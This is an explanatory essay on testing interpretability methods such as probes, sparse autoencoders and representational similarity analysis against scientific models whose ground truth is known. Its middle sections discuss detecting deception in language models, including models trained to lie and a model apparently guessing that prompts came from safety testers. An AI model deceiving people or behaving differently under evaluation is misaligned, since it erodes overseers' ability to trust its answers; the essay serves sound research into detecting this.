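# Using scientific models with known ground truth to calibrate interpretability methods

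## Interpretability tools and the lack of known answers

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network, called parameters, until the network does its task well. Because nobody chooses these numbers by hand, developers usually cannot say how a network reaches a given answer, even though they know how they trained it and can observe what it does. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by examining the network's internals. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a practical standard for success: people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

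Safety is one of the main reasons for this work. If a language model misled its testers, its answers would be poor evidence of its honesty, so researchers hope to find better evidence in the computation behind the answers. That evidence can be no more reliable than the tools that produce it, and for several concepts that matter to safety, such as deception, hidden goals and awareness of being tested, nobody has an independent answer to check the tools against. Researchers may be able to check them on networks trained on scientific data instead, because biologists, chemists and physicists have already established many facts about what those networks model.

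### What the tools take in and give back

When a language model processes a sentence, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations change with every input, unlike the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space, often with thousands of dimensions, and measure directions and distances there. A single number in the list seldom has one clear meaning, because the same artificial neuron tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so most tools look for patterns across many numbers.

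A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from the activations. Researchers collect inputs, label each one (for example, as true or false), record the activations and fit the probe to the labels. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights learned from the labelled examples and *b* is a constant. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the probe outputs "true". The weights also define a direction in activation space, which researchers often treat as the location of the concept.

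A probe that does well on new examples shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and they recommend probing only as a source of hypotheses.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rests on the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that only a few of them are present at any one time. The SAE is itself a small network with two layers. The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list:

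*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes the SAE to make an accurate copy using few features. This produces a dictionary of unnamed features. A person or another language model then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) loses information when it reconstructs a model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 had to work from activations reconstructed by an SAE with 16 million features. It predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training data. SAEs trained on chat conversations had good features for the refusal of harmful requests, but SAEs trained on general text did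 not.

Probes and SAEs only observe activations. To learn whether a network uses a pattern, researchers intervene by changing activations in the middle of a computation and watching the output. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. The prompts might be "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If activations from the Italy run make the network answer "Rome" to the France prompt, they carry information about the country. The test reveals nothing about what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. In ablation, researchers delete activations, often by setting them to zero, and measure what the network can no longer do. Interventions like these can force a network into internal states that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally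 works.

Steering adds a fixed vector to a network's activations as the network produces its output. Researchers choose a vector whose direction they think represents a concept, and if the output changes as they predicted, this supports their interpretation. For example, researchers found that one direction in chat models has a causal role in refusing harmful requests.

Linear probes, SAEs and steering all treat a concept as a straight direction, but models represent some quantities on curved manifolds. A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close even if it bends overall, like a curved wire or the surface of the Earth. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. To break lines of text at the right width, the model tracks how many characters the current line already holds, and its activations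 for the different counts lie on curved, low-dimensional manifolds. Geometric methods take the activations for many inputs and return a shape, with a position on it for each input. They can then measure distance both along the shape and straight through the surrounding space. These distances can differ a good deal, just as the route from London to Sydney over the Earth's surface is longer than a straight tunnel between them.

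### Plausible readings and correct ones

People have to interpret the output of all these tools, and people are good at finding meaning. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues cite, annotators tried to interpret directions in the activations of BERT, an older language model. Their answers changed dramatically with the dataset that supplied the example sentences. Other researchers have found plausible explanations even for directions they picked arbitrarily. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often presented such hypotheses as conclusions.

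Its remedy is to test whether a description makes good predictions about the network. A correct description should let researchers predict the effect of ablating a component, or explain why the network fails on odd inputs. After working out how an image network detects curves, one group replaced the relevant parts with simple handmade ones to see whether the network still worked.

A more direct check compares the tool's output with ground truth, an answer established independently of the tool. Researchers have built networks whose correct explanation they know in advance, either by setting the weights by hand or by compiling a short program into them. These networks are small and artificial, though, and the review warns that methods developed on toy models may fail in the settings that matter for safety.

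### Why nobody can label deception

A company that wants to detect when its language model deceives someone would naturally choose a linear probe, trained on the model's activations to distinguish deceptive conversations from honest ones. In 2025, a team at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, published such a probe. It reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flagged 1% of the responses that weren't deceptive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a replication at the UK's AI Security Institute, which found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's detection threshold. After the team corrected it, the 96% figure fell to 73.2%.

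Anyone with the code can adjust a detector's threshold, but labelled examples are harder to get. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers currently lack the labelled examples such a detector needs. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A false statement alone doesn't meet that definition, so whoever labels an example has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and a transcript doesn't establish either.

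Smith and colleagues discuss a case from MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House. An incident has occurred that nobody else knows about, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were. MASK's rules would mark the reply as dishonest, since it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But Gemini also described itself snapping to attention with adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a thriller. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the scene as real. If it was writing fiction, it was not being deceptive, just as a novelist doesn't deceive the reader when a character lies. They also asked Gemini to guess the job of the person most likely to write such prompts. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning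 engineer, which it seldom did for prompts from real users.

A misleading answer can also be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without thinking about what they believe, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably works in a similar way. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to conclude. Safety researchers worry most about this kind of deception. To distinguish it from a reflex, they would have to vary the situation, especially what the model has reason to think about its audience, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

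The prompt may also have changed the model's beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning and stopped only when given strong contrary evidence or jailbreak-like prompts. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Labeling "I am Qwen" a lie assumes that Gemini still believes it is not Qwen, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

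Observers of animals can avoid such problems because they can assume they know an animal's basic drives. If a dog wants food, its movements show where it thinks the food is. Researchers are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and when the model only converses, it takes no actions that could contradict its words.

The usual workarounds run into the same problem. Detecting statements the model knows to be false, rather than deceptive intent, still requires labels for what the model believes. The model's written reasoning provides clear labels when it states a plan to deceive. But a test built on those labels counts every unwritten deception as honest, so it cannot distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of talk about deception. Some teams train models to lie. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these "model organisms" and found limited evidence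 that the models hold the beliefs they are meant to be lying about, which makes both the good and the bad scores of earlier detectors hard to interpret. They also argue that the approach is circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something else is already a form of lie detection, so testers can only use lies that someone can detect in at least some setting. Smith and colleagues think strategic deception is identifiable in principle and attribute the difficulty to today's "petri dish" examples.

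A probe fitted to doubtful labels may pick up a confound, a property that tends to accompany the intended one and could produce the same result. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looks for confounds in eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. In one test, the model gets the sum 7 + 6 and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, while a wrong answer, 11, appears in square brackets as instructed. A probe for truth should score the 13 higher. The other two tests set truth against the answer the model was more likely to give, and against the private belief of a character the model was playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers could find these faults because they chose questions whose answers anyone can check.

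### Testing the tools where science has the answer

The proposal extends that approach from arithmetic to science. Before researchers rely on a tool to find deception, they would try it on networks whose subject matter people understand independently. The candidates are scientific foundation models, which are large networks that researchers train on a broad body of scientific data and can then adapt to many tasks. Training usually needs no labels, because the network learns to predict parts of the data that the developers hide, such as the next letter in a stretch of DNA, a missing piece of a molecule's formula, the next position of a planet or the activity of a gene in a cell.

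A DNA model can be trained without being shown the tree of life, the branching diagram of how species descend from common ancestors. Biologists worked out the tree without the model, so the two together can be used to test interpretability methods. If a geometric method finds a surface in the model's activations on which related species sit close together, researchers can score the method by comparing distances on the surface with distances on the tree. Calibrating the method means collecting such scores over many facts, including some the model could not have learned, to measure how often the method is right and how often it reports something that is absent.

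The most explicit advocates of this approach are interpretability researchers who work on biological models. They argue mainly that biology supplies ground truth: protein structures, curated databases of molecular pathways, and experiments in which biologists switch off a gene and record how the cell responds. Language offers little comparable ground truth. Biological models also tend to be small, which makes an exhaustive analysis at least conceivable. One version of Geneformer, a much-studied model of gene activity in single cells, has 316 million parameters, while large language models have many billions. Some advocates add that understanding cell models better does little to speed up general-purpose AI. They also caution that biological databases are incomplete and favour well-studied genes, so when a tool and a database disagree, the database may be wrong.

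The review by Sharkey and colleagues indirectly supports this. It calls for benchmarks with known explanations and for a few open networks that take little compute and that many groups would study in depth, as geneticists do with the fruit fly. It also notes that the vast majority of mechanistic work has covered only three families of model, one for images and two for text, so it is unclear how far the methods carry over to other models. Scientific models would widen that range, and unlike handmade networks, they learn from real data through ordinary training. However, when researchers compile a program into a network, the known answer describes the network itself, whereas the tree of life describes species, and a network trained on their DNA may or may not contain such a tree.

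## What a scientific fact can establish about a model's internals

Suppose researchers run a probe on a DNA model and recover the tree of life from its activations. To get from a fact about species to a verdict on the probe, researchers have to rely on a chain of five claims:

1. The fact holds in the world. These species really did branch off from one another in this order.
2. The input carries information about it. A stretch of DNA that is identical in every species reveals nothing about which of them are close relatives.
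3. The model performs a task that benefits from it. Information about a species' relatives could help a model predict hidden letters in its DNA.
4. The fact is decodable, meaning that someone could recover it from the activations.
5. The model uses it, so that changing the relevant activations changes the output as the fact would predict.

Science supports only the first claim. The others concern the data, the training task and the network, and each needs its own evidence. A model may not need a fact even when its input fully determines it. For instance, a model may be able to predict a planet's next position using Kepler's description of the orbit, without computing Newton's gravitational force.

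Philosophers distinguish decodability from use in a similar way. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a language model represents a property: its activations must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information to perform its task. Harding also wants to allow for misrepresentation, which matters for testbeds. A DNA model might have learned a tree with some branches in the wrong place. Scoring a tool against the true tree would then penalize it for accurately reporting the tree the model learned.

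### What a positive result leaves open

Networks can hold information that does not help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. A probe for tense still scored between 78% and 83% on these networks, compared with 80% to 83% on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary text and 50% for guessing.

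Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers used random starting vectors, the scores fell to between 61% and 64%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training. They also tried an artificial task, judging whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* into half the strings at random, and a probe could detect its presence well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

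Even when a network uses a concept, a probe for that concept may rely on different parts of the activations than the network does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model they instructed to judge factual statements incorrectly. They split the activations into SAE features and ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting the shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. For this one model and task, the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features drove the answers.

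A probe can also respond to a confound, even when its accuracy is high. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a simple proof. Suppose a probe should detect whether a restaurant review praises the service. Let *T* be 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let *N* be 1 if it praises the food and 0 if it doesn't. One probe outputs *T* and another outputs *T* + 0.5*N*. The second gives reviews that praise the service a score of 1 or 1.5, and gives the rest 0 or 0.5. Both probes therefore rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, so both get a perfect score on the standard measure. But adding praise for the food alone also raises the second probe's output.

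Klein found that real probes behave like this. In one experiment, opinions of the food and the service agreed in 90% of the training reviews. Klein then measured how far the "service" score moved in reviews where people had changed only the opinion of the food. The score moved by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe, among probes of the language model Qwen2.5-7B that had statistically equivalent accuracy. When food and service were uncorrelated in the training data, the score moved by 2% to 28% of that gap for the most accurate probes.

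Scientific data contain many such correlations. Closely related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the letters G and C in their DNA, so a probe that tracked only those proportions could reproduce part of the tree. But biologists can measure the proportions and check whether the probe still works on distantly related bacteria with similar proportions. Like Klein's method, this check covers only the confounds that someone has thought of.

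### When the tool finds nothing

When an interpretability tool fails to find a known scientific fact in a model's activations, the result is ambiguous. The scientific reference may be wrong, the input may lack the information, or the model may never have learned the fact. The result is evidence against the tool only if the fact was in the activations, but the tool's output looks the same in every case.

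*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies a small language model trained on 16 million chess games. The model's only input was the list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". It still predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without keeping track of the pieces. Linear probes recovered the position almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1.

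The team then tested SAEs on the same activations. For each of 768 possible facts, such as "there is a white knight on f3", they looked for the single feature that predicted it best. Even the best SAE averaged only 0.48. A rule that combined several features reconstructed the board much better, scoring 0.85, so part of the problem was that the SAE had spread the information across several features. Researchers who had looked only for one feature per fact might have concluded that the model represented about half the board.

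They could avoid this mistake because they had a second tool and strong evidence from the model's behaviour. The same checks can help with a scientific model. If the model does well on a task that is impossible without the fact, a negative result counts against the tool. If the model could do the task another way, it may have learned that instead.

Ravichander and colleagues, asking what information a network relies on, write that "a negative result here can be more meaningful than a positive one". A network can't rely on information it doesn't have, but a negative result shows that the information is absent only if the probe would have found it had it been there. Researchers first recovered the board from a model of the game Othello with a nonlinear probe, and a later team showed that a linear one was enough. The model tends to record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather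 than whether it is black or white, so a linear probe for color can miss what the model has learned.

### Exact, measured and inferred facts

The reliability of the reference varies from one science to another, and some facts are exact. When researchers simulate planets, they choose the law of gravity and compute the force at every step, so they know the force as precisely as the computer can store it. Atomic number is also exact, because it is the number of protons in an atom's nucleus, which defines the element. If a tool's output conflicts with facts like these, either the tool or the model is wrong.

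Other facts come from measurements, such as those biologists make after switching off a gene. These measurements are noisy, the gene may be only partly switched off, and its effects can differ between cell types. Repeating the experiment shows how closely we can expect an interpretability tool to match the results. If, hypothetically, two runs agree on only 80% of the effects, we shouldn't expect a tool to agree with either run on 95%.

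An evolutionary tree is an inference, because nobody watched the species diverge. Biologists compare the species' genes and use a statistical model to estimate the most plausible branching order. The Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB), a widely used reference, estimates its tree of bacteria from 120 genes. To save computing time, its curators randomly select 42 positions from each gene's protein, about 5,000 in all. Choosing the genes also takes judgement. *Back from the dead*, which built an earlier tree, started with 178 candidate genes and dropped 69 because copies of them had conflicting evolutionary histories in more than 1% of the trusted genomes.

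The reference also changes over time. GTDB's *RELEASE NOTES* report that release R11-RS232 covers 901,341 genomes in 199,923 species clusters. GTDB also announced that, for this release, the curators added a step to remove compositional bias before they infer the trees. This bias arises when species have similar proportions of the building blocks in their sequences for reasons other than being closely related, which can make them look more closely related than they are. A tool's score could therefore change between releases even if neither the tool nor the model did.

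Compositional bias also causes a problem because biologists infer the tree from the same kind of data that the model takes as input. Two distantly related species with similar DNA composition might end up too close together in both the tree and the model's activations. The tool would then score well for matching an error in the tree. Fossils and other evidence that doesn't come from DNA can help catch such errors, though bacteria leave few useful fossils.

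### Networks with planted answers

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a network to run a program they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are *x*. The compiler breaks the program into operations and builds a piece of the network for each. A lookup layer checks whether a letter is *x*, and an attention head, which gathers information from other positions, computes the fraction. The compiler gives each variable its own direction in the activations.

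The finished network uses 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the current letter is *x*, and one holds the fraction. Researchers know exactly where the last two are and what they do, and an interpretability tool should be able to find them. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 programs for tests of this kind.

Compiled networks, however, look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms, most of them taken from compiled networks. During training, they patched activations from one input into the network's run on another, made the matching swap in the known algorithm and penalised the network if the two results differed. They also penalised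 it if the output changed when they patched a component that should have played no part. Otherwise the network could have appeared to follow the algorithm while doing some of the computation in those components.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five tools that trace which components perform a task. ACDC, which intervenes on the network, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing. Earlier comparisons had found no clear difference between the two, but they largely used human analyses of trained networks as the standard of correctness, and those analyses may have been wrong.

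Forcing a network to follow an algorithm can have side effects. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, which measure how much the output responds to slight internal changes. Some of the tools that performed worse depend on gradients, so the unusual training may have put them at a disadvantage. Setting some supposedly irrelevant components to zero also changed the output. This method of ablation is known to be unreliable, but the team acknowledged that the planted algorithms might not describe the networks entirely accurately. They call the benchmark a worst-case analysis and argue that a tool that fails on it won't work on the largest language models. The small gradients weaken that argument, because a tool could fail on the benchmark for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary networks.

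For the same reason, a score on InterpBench means less than a score on a test of a model's capabilities. When a language model solves more programming problems, it has become better, at least roughly, at the task its developers care about. A tool that does better on InterpBench has become better at analysing networks built for the benchmark. Researchers force these networks to learn a known algorithm because a network trained in the normal way may not learn the one they expect, but they then can't be sure that the result resembles a normal network. Benchmark designers can reduce this problem, but a rising score can't replace controls and independent checks.

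The problem also affects model organisms, language models that researchers train to have a known hidden trait. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that these models' interpretability "strongly depends on training methodology", in the words of its subtitle.

Planted answers are still useful for exposing misleading measures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, then trained four types of SAE on them. Three of the four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. On a real language model, where nobody has a list of the true features, researchers might have taken the 71% as a sign of success.

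Chess and Othello models fall between planted algorithms and scientific models. They learn by ordinary training, and the rules of the game determine the exact position after every move. Because legal moves depend on the position, researchers have good reason to expect the model to track it. But results from board games may not carry over to language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that far more SAE features are active at once in an Othello model than in language models, which suggests the two store information differently. Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers chose which facts to look for, so their scores may miss other concepts the model has learned.

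Scientific models learn from messier data and let researchers test a much wider range of facts, but with less certainty about what the network should contain.

### Measuring how often a tool is wrong

Calibration requires measuring how often the tool reports a concept when it is present (its sensitivity), as well as how often it does so when the concept is absent (its false-positive rate).

To measure a tool's sensitivity, researchers need networks that definitely contain the concept, but a scientific fact can be true without a model having learned it. Suppose a tool correctly detects 60 out of 100 established facts in a cell model. If the model has learned all 100, the tool's sensitivity is 60%. If it has learned only 75, the sensitivity is 80%. Dividing the number of detections by the number of known facts therefore gives a minimum for sensitivity, as long as the detections are real. Networks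 that play board games or contain planted algorithms can provide a more direct estimate.

Cases where a concept is absent are easier to find. Researchers can shuffle the labels, for example by assigning species to random places on the tree, and fit the tool again. Any success must come from chance or memorisation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a similar method for language models that gives each word a random label. A probe can still score well by memorising the words, so a high score on the real labels means little unless the score on the random ones is much lower. This risk grows with the probe's flexibility, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a sufficiently expressive probe can achieve high accuracy by exploiting noise even when the activations contain no relevant information.

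Another option is to look for a property that can't be inferred from the input. A genome's DNA, for instance, shouldn't indicate which laboratory sequenced it. But laboratories specialise, and if one works mainly on gut bacteria, a probe could predict the laboratory from the species. Researchers would have to compare laboratories that sequenced the same species.

Shuffling labels breaks their link to confounds as well as to the real property, so it can't show how often confounds cause false positives. Measuring that requires cases where the confound is present and the property isn't, like Klein's edited reviews. The right test also depends on the claim. In Ravichander and colleagues' networks, tense was decodable but useless for the task, so it would be correct to report that tense was decodable but a false positive to report that the networks needed it. Untrained networks could also provide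 negatives, although they can contain more information about their inputs than one might expect.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the false-positive rate matters. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models contain a concept. A tool with a sensitivity of 0.9 will detect the concept in 180 of those 200. If its false-positive rate is 0.3, it will also falsely detect the concept in 240 of the 800 models that lack it. Only 180 of its 420 detections are correct, so a detection raises the probability that a model contains the concept from 0.2 to 0.43. If the false-positive rate is 0.05, there are only 40 false detections, and a detection raises the probability to 180/220, or 0.82.

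The general formula, known as Bayes' theorem, is

P(present | detected) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the probability before the test, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false-positive rate.

Sensitivity matters more when the tool finds nothing. With a false-positive rate of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 0.9, a negative result lowers the probability from 0.2 to about 0.03. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the probability falls only to about 0.12.

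Researchers also need many negative cases to show that false positives are rare. Suppose a tool raises no false alarms on 20 models that lack a concept. If its actual false-positive rate were *f*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *f*)²⁰, which is 5% when *f* is about 0.14. So at 95% confidence, the test can't rule out a rate of nearly 14%. At that rate, a detection in the example above would raise the probability to only about 0.62. It would take 59 negative cases without a false alarm to bring the upper limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

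These figures assume that the cases are independent. Twenty shuffled versions of the same species labels, all tested on one DNA model, share the same activations and many of the same quirks, so they give less information than 20 separate models would. The true limit could be well above 14%.

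## How representational similarity analysis works

A probe usually tests for a property that each input has by itself, such as whether a statement is true. The tree of life is a set of relationships between species, so testing whether a DNA model has learned it means comparing how all the species are arranged in the model's activations and in the tree. The model represents each species with thousands of activations, while the tree consists of branches with lengths. No activation corresponds to a particular branch, so researchers can't match the two number by number.

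Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets around this by comparing distances. Road atlases often include a chart of the distances between cities. The chart gives no coordinates, but it shows how the cities lie relative to one another, and readers can compare it with a chart from another atlas even if one uses miles and the other kilometres. RSA makes a similar chart, called a distance matrix, for each of two systems, using the same items in both, and then measures how well the two matrices agree.

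The method comes from neuroscience. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini wanted to test computational models against recordings of brain activity. Comparing the two directly would have meant matching units of the model to voxels, the small blocks that a functional MRI (fMRI) scan divides the brain into. The same problem arises when comparing two people, two species or two kinds of scanner. Distance matrices can be compared without this matching. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, for example, used 24 objects to compare fMRI scans, electrical recordings from the scalp and the layers of an artificial network. Each source gave 276 distances, one for every pair of objects.

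Neuroscientists typically use RSA to find out which of several models best matches a brain region. In a scientific testbed, the network takes the place of the brain, and the reference distances come from established facts, such as the branch lengths between two species on the evolutionary tree.

### Building the distance matrices

Researchers first choose *n* items that appear in both systems. There is one distance per pair of items, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in total, so 20 species yield 190 distances and 100 species yield 4,950. Researchers then run each item through the network and record the activations at one layer. They often average these over tokens, and sometimes over several inputs for the same item, to get a single list *x*ᵢ for item *i*.

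Next, they choose how to measure the distance between two lists. Three common measures give different answers for simple patterns. The table compares the pattern (1, 2, 3) with its double, (2, 4, 6), and with (3, 4, 5), which adds 2 to every number.

| Distance | Formula | To (2, 4, 6) | To (3, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √Σₖ(*x*ᵢₖ − *x*ⱼₖ)² | 3.74 | 3.46 |
| Cosine | 1 − *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ / (‖*x*ᵢ‖ ‖*x*ⱼ‖) | 0 | 0.017 |
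| Correlation | 1 − *r*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) | 0 | 0 |

Here *k* runs over the activations in a list, ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*, and *r* is the Pearson correlation. Cosine distance depends only on the direction of a pattern and ignores its overall strength. Correlation distance also ignores its average level. This can be useful if strength and level are irrelevant to the question, but it can mislead when two items barely activate a layer. Their patterns may then be mostly noise. Two noise patterns have a correlation near zero, which puts the items at a distance of about 1 even though the layer hardly distinguishes them.

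Noise also affects Euclidean distance. Brain recordings are noisier in some channels than in others, and neighbouring channels often share noise. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by giving less weight to differences in noisy directions:

*d*²(*i*, *j*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)

In this formula, the matrix Σ describes how much noise each channel has and how much noise each pair of channels shares. Even this distance is too large on average. If two items have identical true patterns, noise still makes their measured patterns differ, so the distance comes out above zero.

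Cross-validation removes this bias. Researchers measure every pattern twice, independently, and calculate the difference between items *i* and *j* in each set of measurements. If these differences are δ₁ and δ₂, the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or "crossnobis", is

*d*²(*i*, *j*) = δ₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ₂

often divided by the number of channels. The noise in δ₁ is unrelated to the noise in δ₂, so their product averages out to the true value. Items with identical true patterns then get an average distance of zero, which means that some individual estimates are negative. Researchers have to keep the negative values, since replacing them with zeros would bring back the bias.

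Noise can affect the distances between an artificial network's representations even though the network normally produces the same activations every time it gets the same input. Researchers may represent a species by averaging the activations over a random sample of its DNA, and another sample would give a somewhat different average. A species with only 10 stretches of DNA in the sample will have a noisier average than one with 1,000, so it will tend to look too far from every other species. Researchers could use a cross-validated distance if they split each species' stretches into two halves.

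### Correlating the distances

A distance matrix is symmetric, because A is as far from B as B is from A, and the distance from an item to itself is normally zero. Researchers therefore list only the entries above the diagonal for each system and correlate the two lists.

A Pearson correlation is highest when the distances in one system are a linear function of those in the other. That is often too much to expect. A biologist might predict that species farther apart on the tree will also be farther apart in a model's activations, without predicting that twice the distance on the tree means twice the distance in the model. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing only the order of the distances. Spearman's correlation does this by replacing each distance with its rank. If there are *m* pairs and no ties, it is

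ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*D*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

where *D* is the difference between a pair's two ranks.

Suppose there are four items, A, B, C and D. The reference distances are those between points at 0, 1, 4 and 6 on a ruler. The model gives the following distances:

| Pair | Reference distance | Rank | Model distance | Rank | *D*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| AC | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
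| AD | 6 | 6 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| BC | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 |
| BD | 5 | 5 | 0.9 | 6 | 1 |
| CD | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. The Pearson correlation is 0.917. The model gets the general layout right, but it places B farther than A from both C and D, while on the ruler A is farther from both.

Ties need more care because some references only sort items into categories, so every pair of items within a category has one distance and every pair across categories has another. Nili and colleagues simulated brain data for 92 items from a structure they had chosen, then tested which of several candidate matrices fitted best. Spearman's correlation ranked two crude categorical matrices above the true one, while Kendall's τ_A ranked the true matrix first. τ_A is the number of pairs of distances that both systems put in the same order, minus the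 number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the four-item example, the systems agree on 13 pairs and disagree on 2, so τ_A = 11/15, or 0.73.

### Testing by relabelling the items

A correlation as high as 0.886 could arise by chance with only four items. The usual significance test for Spearman's correlation treats the six distances as independent. Six distances can be ranked in 720 orders, and 12 of these match the reference at least as well as the model's order does. That gives a one-sided *p*-value of 12/720, or 0.017, which most researchers would call significant.

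The distances aren't independent, though. Each item appears in three of the six pairs, so moving A changes AB, AC and AD together. The Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967, allows for this by shuffling the items rather than the individual distances. Researchers keep the reference matrix fixed, reassign the item names in the model's matrix, and recalculate the correlation for each relabelling. The *p*-value is the share of relabellings, including the original labelling, that give a correlation at least as high as the original correlation.

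Four items have only 24 relabellings. Three reach 0.886 or more: the original, one that ties with it, and one that swaps A and B and matches the reference perfectly. The *p*-value is therefore 3/24, or 0.125, which is more than seven times the earlier figure and no longer significant. Even if the original had been the single best of the 24, the *p*-value would have been 1/24, or 0.042.

More items make the test much more informative. Nili and colleagues say it needs at least seven, since six allow only 720 relabellings, and their software requires 20. Twenty items have more than two quintillion relabellings, so researchers try a random sample. If they try 9,999 and none gives as good a match as the original labelling, the *p*-value is 1/10,000, because the original is counted too. A confound can also produce a small *p*-value, which shows only that the match would be unlikely if the labels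 were interchangeable.

### How high the correlation could go

Noise lowers the correlation even when a model is correct, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the score a perfect model would get on the available data. Nili and colleagues calculate it from how much each participant's distance matrix differs from the others'.

To estimate an upper limit on a model's score, researchers find the single matrix that correlates best, on average, with everyone's matrices. For Pearson's correlation, this is the average of the standardised matrices. No model can score higher than this matrix, which is fitted even to the noise in these particular people's data. For a lower limit, researchers compare each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's. This average is itself noisy, so a perfect model should do at least as well. A model that scores 0.6 fits as well as the data can show if the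 limits are 0.55 and 0.65, but leaves a lot unexplained if they are 0.90 and 0.95.

In a scientific testbed, much of the noise may be in the reference. For example, biologists could estimate an evolutionary tree several times from different sets of genes and use the agreement between the trees to set a ceiling. This would capture only the errors that vary between trees. An error shared by all the trees would raise the apparent ceiling.

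### Centered kernel alignment

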